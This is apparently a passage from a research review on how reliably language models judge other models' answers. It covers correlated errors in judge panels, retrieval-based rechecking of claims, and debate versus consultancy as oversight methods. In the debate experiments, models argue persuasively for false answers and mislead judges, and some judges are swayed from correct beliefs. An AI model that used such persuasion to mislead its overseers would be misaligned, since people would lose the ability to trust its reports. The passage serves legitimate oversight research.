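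The system never rechecks a claim that the panel has rejected, so it did not reduce false rejections, and the share of true claims it accepted stayed at 58% for the number set and 64% for the name set. Zhou and Lin chose this design because they consider false acceptances more dangerous. Sending only the claims on which the judges disagreed to the source raised acceptance of true claims to 76% and 84%, but did not remove the false claims that all three judges had accepted.

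Those results used passages that the benchmark's creators had already matched to the claims. In practice, someone has to find them. The researchers therefore tried BM25, a standard keyword search, on SciFact. Among the false claims, its top three sentences included relevant evidence only 44% of the time, and its top sentence only 30%. They again rechecked only the claims that the panel had accepted without a source:

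| Source used for rechecking | True claims accepted, of 190 | False claims accepted, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | 40 |
| Full abstract of the right paper | 96 | 3 |
| Top search result | 56 | 3 |
| Top three search results | 62 | 4 |

When shown the top three search results, the judges rejected 51 true claims that they had accepted from memory. The poor search kept false acceptances low largely by making the judges reject more claims, both true and false. Their prompt did not let them answer that the source left the question unsettled, so an irrelevant sentence could count against a true claim. Adding that answer as a third option would allow such cases to go to a person or a second search.

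### Why votes help only when judges make different mistakes

Suppose that each of three judges rejects a share r of correct answers, and that their errors are independent. The majority rejects a correct answer when at least two of them do:

majority's false-rejection rate = 3r²(1 − r) + r³

If three judges each independently reject 20% of correct answers, the majority rejects 10.4% of them, and a panel of five would reject 5.8%. But if all the judges reject the same 20%, the panel also rejects 20%, however many judges it has.

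Voting can even make a wrong verdict more likely on a particular question. If 70% of available models hold the same misconception, a single judge picked at random has a 70% chance of rejecting the correct answer. The chance rises to 78% for a panel of three and 84% for a panel of five. For the question about Malta, a panel of models trained before 2024 would probably vote unanimously for George Vella.

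Zhou and Lin measured this dependence with a ratio they call false-consensus lift:

lift = share of corrupted claims that all judges accept / product of the judges' separate false-acceptance rates

Among the changed numbers that GPT-4o could recognise as wrong, all three judges accepted 15.9%. Independent errors would have given about 5%, so the lift, the ratio of the observed share to the expected one, was 3.1. For changed names, the shares were 3.1% and about 0.2%, a lift of 18. The three judges came from different companies, but this did not make their errors independent.

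The ratio covers only false acceptances, but the paper's other figures allow a similar calculation for false rejections. In the number set, the average judge rejected about 46% of the true claims. If the judges had erred independently, all three would have rejected the same true claim at most 10% of the time (0.46³), but all three rejected 24% of the true claims. In the name set, the figure would be at most 5% under independence, but all three rejected 16%.

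A different voting rule cannot repair this. These are the shares of claims in the number set that each rule would accept, with the last line calculated from the number of claims on which the judges disagreed:

| Accept a claim if | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges accept it | 27% | 20% |
| At least two accept it | 58% | 43% |
| At least one accepts it | 76% | 65% |

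A more lenient rule rejects fewer true claims but accepts almost as many additional false ones. The votes contained little information about which dates and quantities were right.

### Larger juries and mixed juries

Asking the same model several times adds even less, because all the votes come from the same weights. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B choose the better of two answers in 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark built to mislead judges. A single vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority vote of three 47.5%, and a majority vote of five 48.2%.

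Those figures are a weak test of voting. The judge did worse than a coin toss, and five independent votes that are each right 46.3% of the time would produce a correct majority only 43% of the time. The rise of 1.9 points also amounts to about eight pairs. The correlations between the votes' errors are better evidence. They ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for a stronger family, MiniMax. A common approximation gives the number of independent votes that K correlated votes are worth:

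effective votes = K / [1 + (K − 1) × correlation]

Five votes from a Qwen3 model were therefore worth about one, and five from a MiniMax model about 1.3. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. The experiment doesn't show how often a larger jury would reject a correct fact, because LLMBar doesn't test factual knowledge and the researchers reported only accuracy on pairs.

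*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, does concern knowledge. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

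More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In the first collection, agreement on errors was only about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company than for otherwise similar models from different companies. Choosing a judge from another company is therefore a weak safeguard. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer, which could make their errors look more alike than they are.

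Smaller tests have found similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that difference must come from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

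Models' confidence is not a reliable way to identify the mistakes they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models got the same six questions wrong, and most of the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with a Claude model were confident. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is, and the paper lists flawed questions as one possible cause.

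### Debate when the judge lacks the text

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They reasoned that lying convincingly should be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be false.

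Debate's early successes came in experiments where the judges could not see a text that the debaters had read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges answered questions about such texts correctly 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person advised them. With AI models as the debaters and advisers, the figures were 78% and 80% respectively. The human advisers often deceived the judges, while the models of the time were poor at defending a false answer.

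*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used language models as judges as well, including a version in which the judge and debaters were the same model and only the debaters had the text. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training debaters to win also made the judge more accurate, although nobody had trained them to improve its accuracy. But the judge was almost as accurate when it read arguments from two advisers who never saw each other's, and one round of debate worked as well as two. The judge therefore seems to have gained more from the information than from the rebuttals.

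These experiments show that debate can give a judge information it lacks, which is easier than correcting a false belief. A judge that has not read a story has no earlier belief about it that would lead it to reject what the debaters say. In some of these experiments, the debaters could also support their claims with verified quotations, so part of the benefit came from retrieval. Because the judge always chose between one true and one false answer, the results give only accuracy, not separate rates of false rejection and false acceptance.

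### Debate when the judge can check the argument

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used no hidden text. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge marked it correct or incorrect. The critic's agreement could reassure a judge inclined to reject a correct solution. Hidden tests or an exact solution determined who was right.

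The team measured how the critic's first statement changed the share of solutions that the judge accepted, compared with seeing the solution alone. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +1.8 | −35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +12.3 | −20.5 |
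| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Opus 4.5 improved in the way closest to what a judge with mistaken beliefs would need. It could solve only 29% of the puzzles and tended to reject correct solutions when judging alone. With the critic's opinion, it accepted a third more of all the correct solutions, while its false acceptances rose by less. For the other two judges that benefited, the critic mainly prevented false acceptances.

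Elasky and colleagues found that success required a critic that was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. In the reviewed cases where a judge reached the right verdict with a critic present, the three successful judges had done their own checking at least 91% of the time. The other two had done so between 16% and 53% of the time, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The study covered only five combinations of models, so these conditions are a plausible explanation but not an established rule.

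Later rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond the critic's opening statement. Debate's advantage over consultancy also shrank with a stronger judge. It fell from 14.0 to 3.3 points on F1, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, when Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model.

This method suits code and puzzles because the judge can test an objection. If the critic names an input on which a program fails, the judge can work through the program with that input. But when the critic says that Myriam Spiteri Debono is president of Malta, a judge without a source can only compare the claim with its own memory.

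### Debate when the judge holds a false belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a judge of factual claims that holds a mistaken belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects such as exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each defending one statement. The judge chose which statement it believed, once before reading the debate and once after.

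In the main tests with language models, the researchers put a general belief in the judge's prompt. Half of the judges received a true one and half a false one, such as that nobody has yet confirmed a planet outside the solar system. In the consultancy version, a single adviser argued for the true statement in some runs and for the false one in others. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy as a judge changed as follows:

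| Belief in the prompt | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate moved this judge further towards whatever it already believed. One reason may be that a debate always includes an argument for the judge's side, which the judge can adopt. A single adviser often argues only for the opposing side. Advice of this kind helped some mistaken judges but misled more of the correct ones, so using a single adviser is a poor remedy.

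Other judges responded differently. Among judges with a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. This was the largest improvement, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the false statement in about four cases out of five. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash also improved.

These figures are limited evidence about judges whose false beliefs come from training, because a prompt supplied the false beliefs here. Without that prompt, Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time, so it usually knew the fact it was told to doubt. The prompt asked the judge to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough, so a judge that kept the false belief may have been following instructions. A judge with a real misconception might be easier to persuade, or it might have no correct knowledge for the debate to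 bring out.

Tests without an assigned belief had mixed results too. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%, so the arguments led this small judge to change many correct judgments to incorrect ones. Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, but that change could be due to chance.

Human judges gained more, choosing the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, while consultancy did not help them. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, although 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining several people's votes after the debate, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

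Yang and colleagues also saw large gains when a weak judge debated a strong one. In pairings with Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on LLMBar rose by about 30 points between the first round and the final decision. But their program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a first-round reply, and it did not track how often this happened, so they do not credit the gain to debate.

### When judges discuss a case with each other

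Carro and colleagues also let panels of language models discuss the debate before voting. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true belief gave up its correct answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief adopted the correct answer in only 17.7%. Requiring consensus reduced the panel's accuracy from 49% to 44%.

Panels that mixed different models did better. In these panels, a judge with the false belief was more likely to give way than a judge without it, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels also had different personas in their prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the personas. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven produced no reliable gain under any procedure.

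### What someone still has to know or check

A source is useful only if there is good reason to trust it and it covers the question. An encyclopaedia article from 2023 would name George Vella as president of Malta, and a judge relying on it would cite it when rejecting the correct answer. Finding current sources takes less expertise than writing a verified reference answer, but a developer should still check a sample of the retrieved passages, including those for rejected answers.

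A developer who uses a panel has to check whether the judges make the same mistakes, which requires claims whose truth is already known. Zhou and Lin used 300 labelled claims for each test of their panel in the FEVER experiments. The developer could also use these claims to measure shared false rejections, by counting how often all the judges reject a true claim. A pass can become unreliable when the kind of error changes. One panel that had passed on the control set accepted 43% of false claims when the errors were altered numbers instead.

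A developer who uses debate needs questions with known answers to establish that the critic is better than the judge. On questions about a recent appointment or an obscure date, the judge also needs a document that the critic can quote and somebody can verify.
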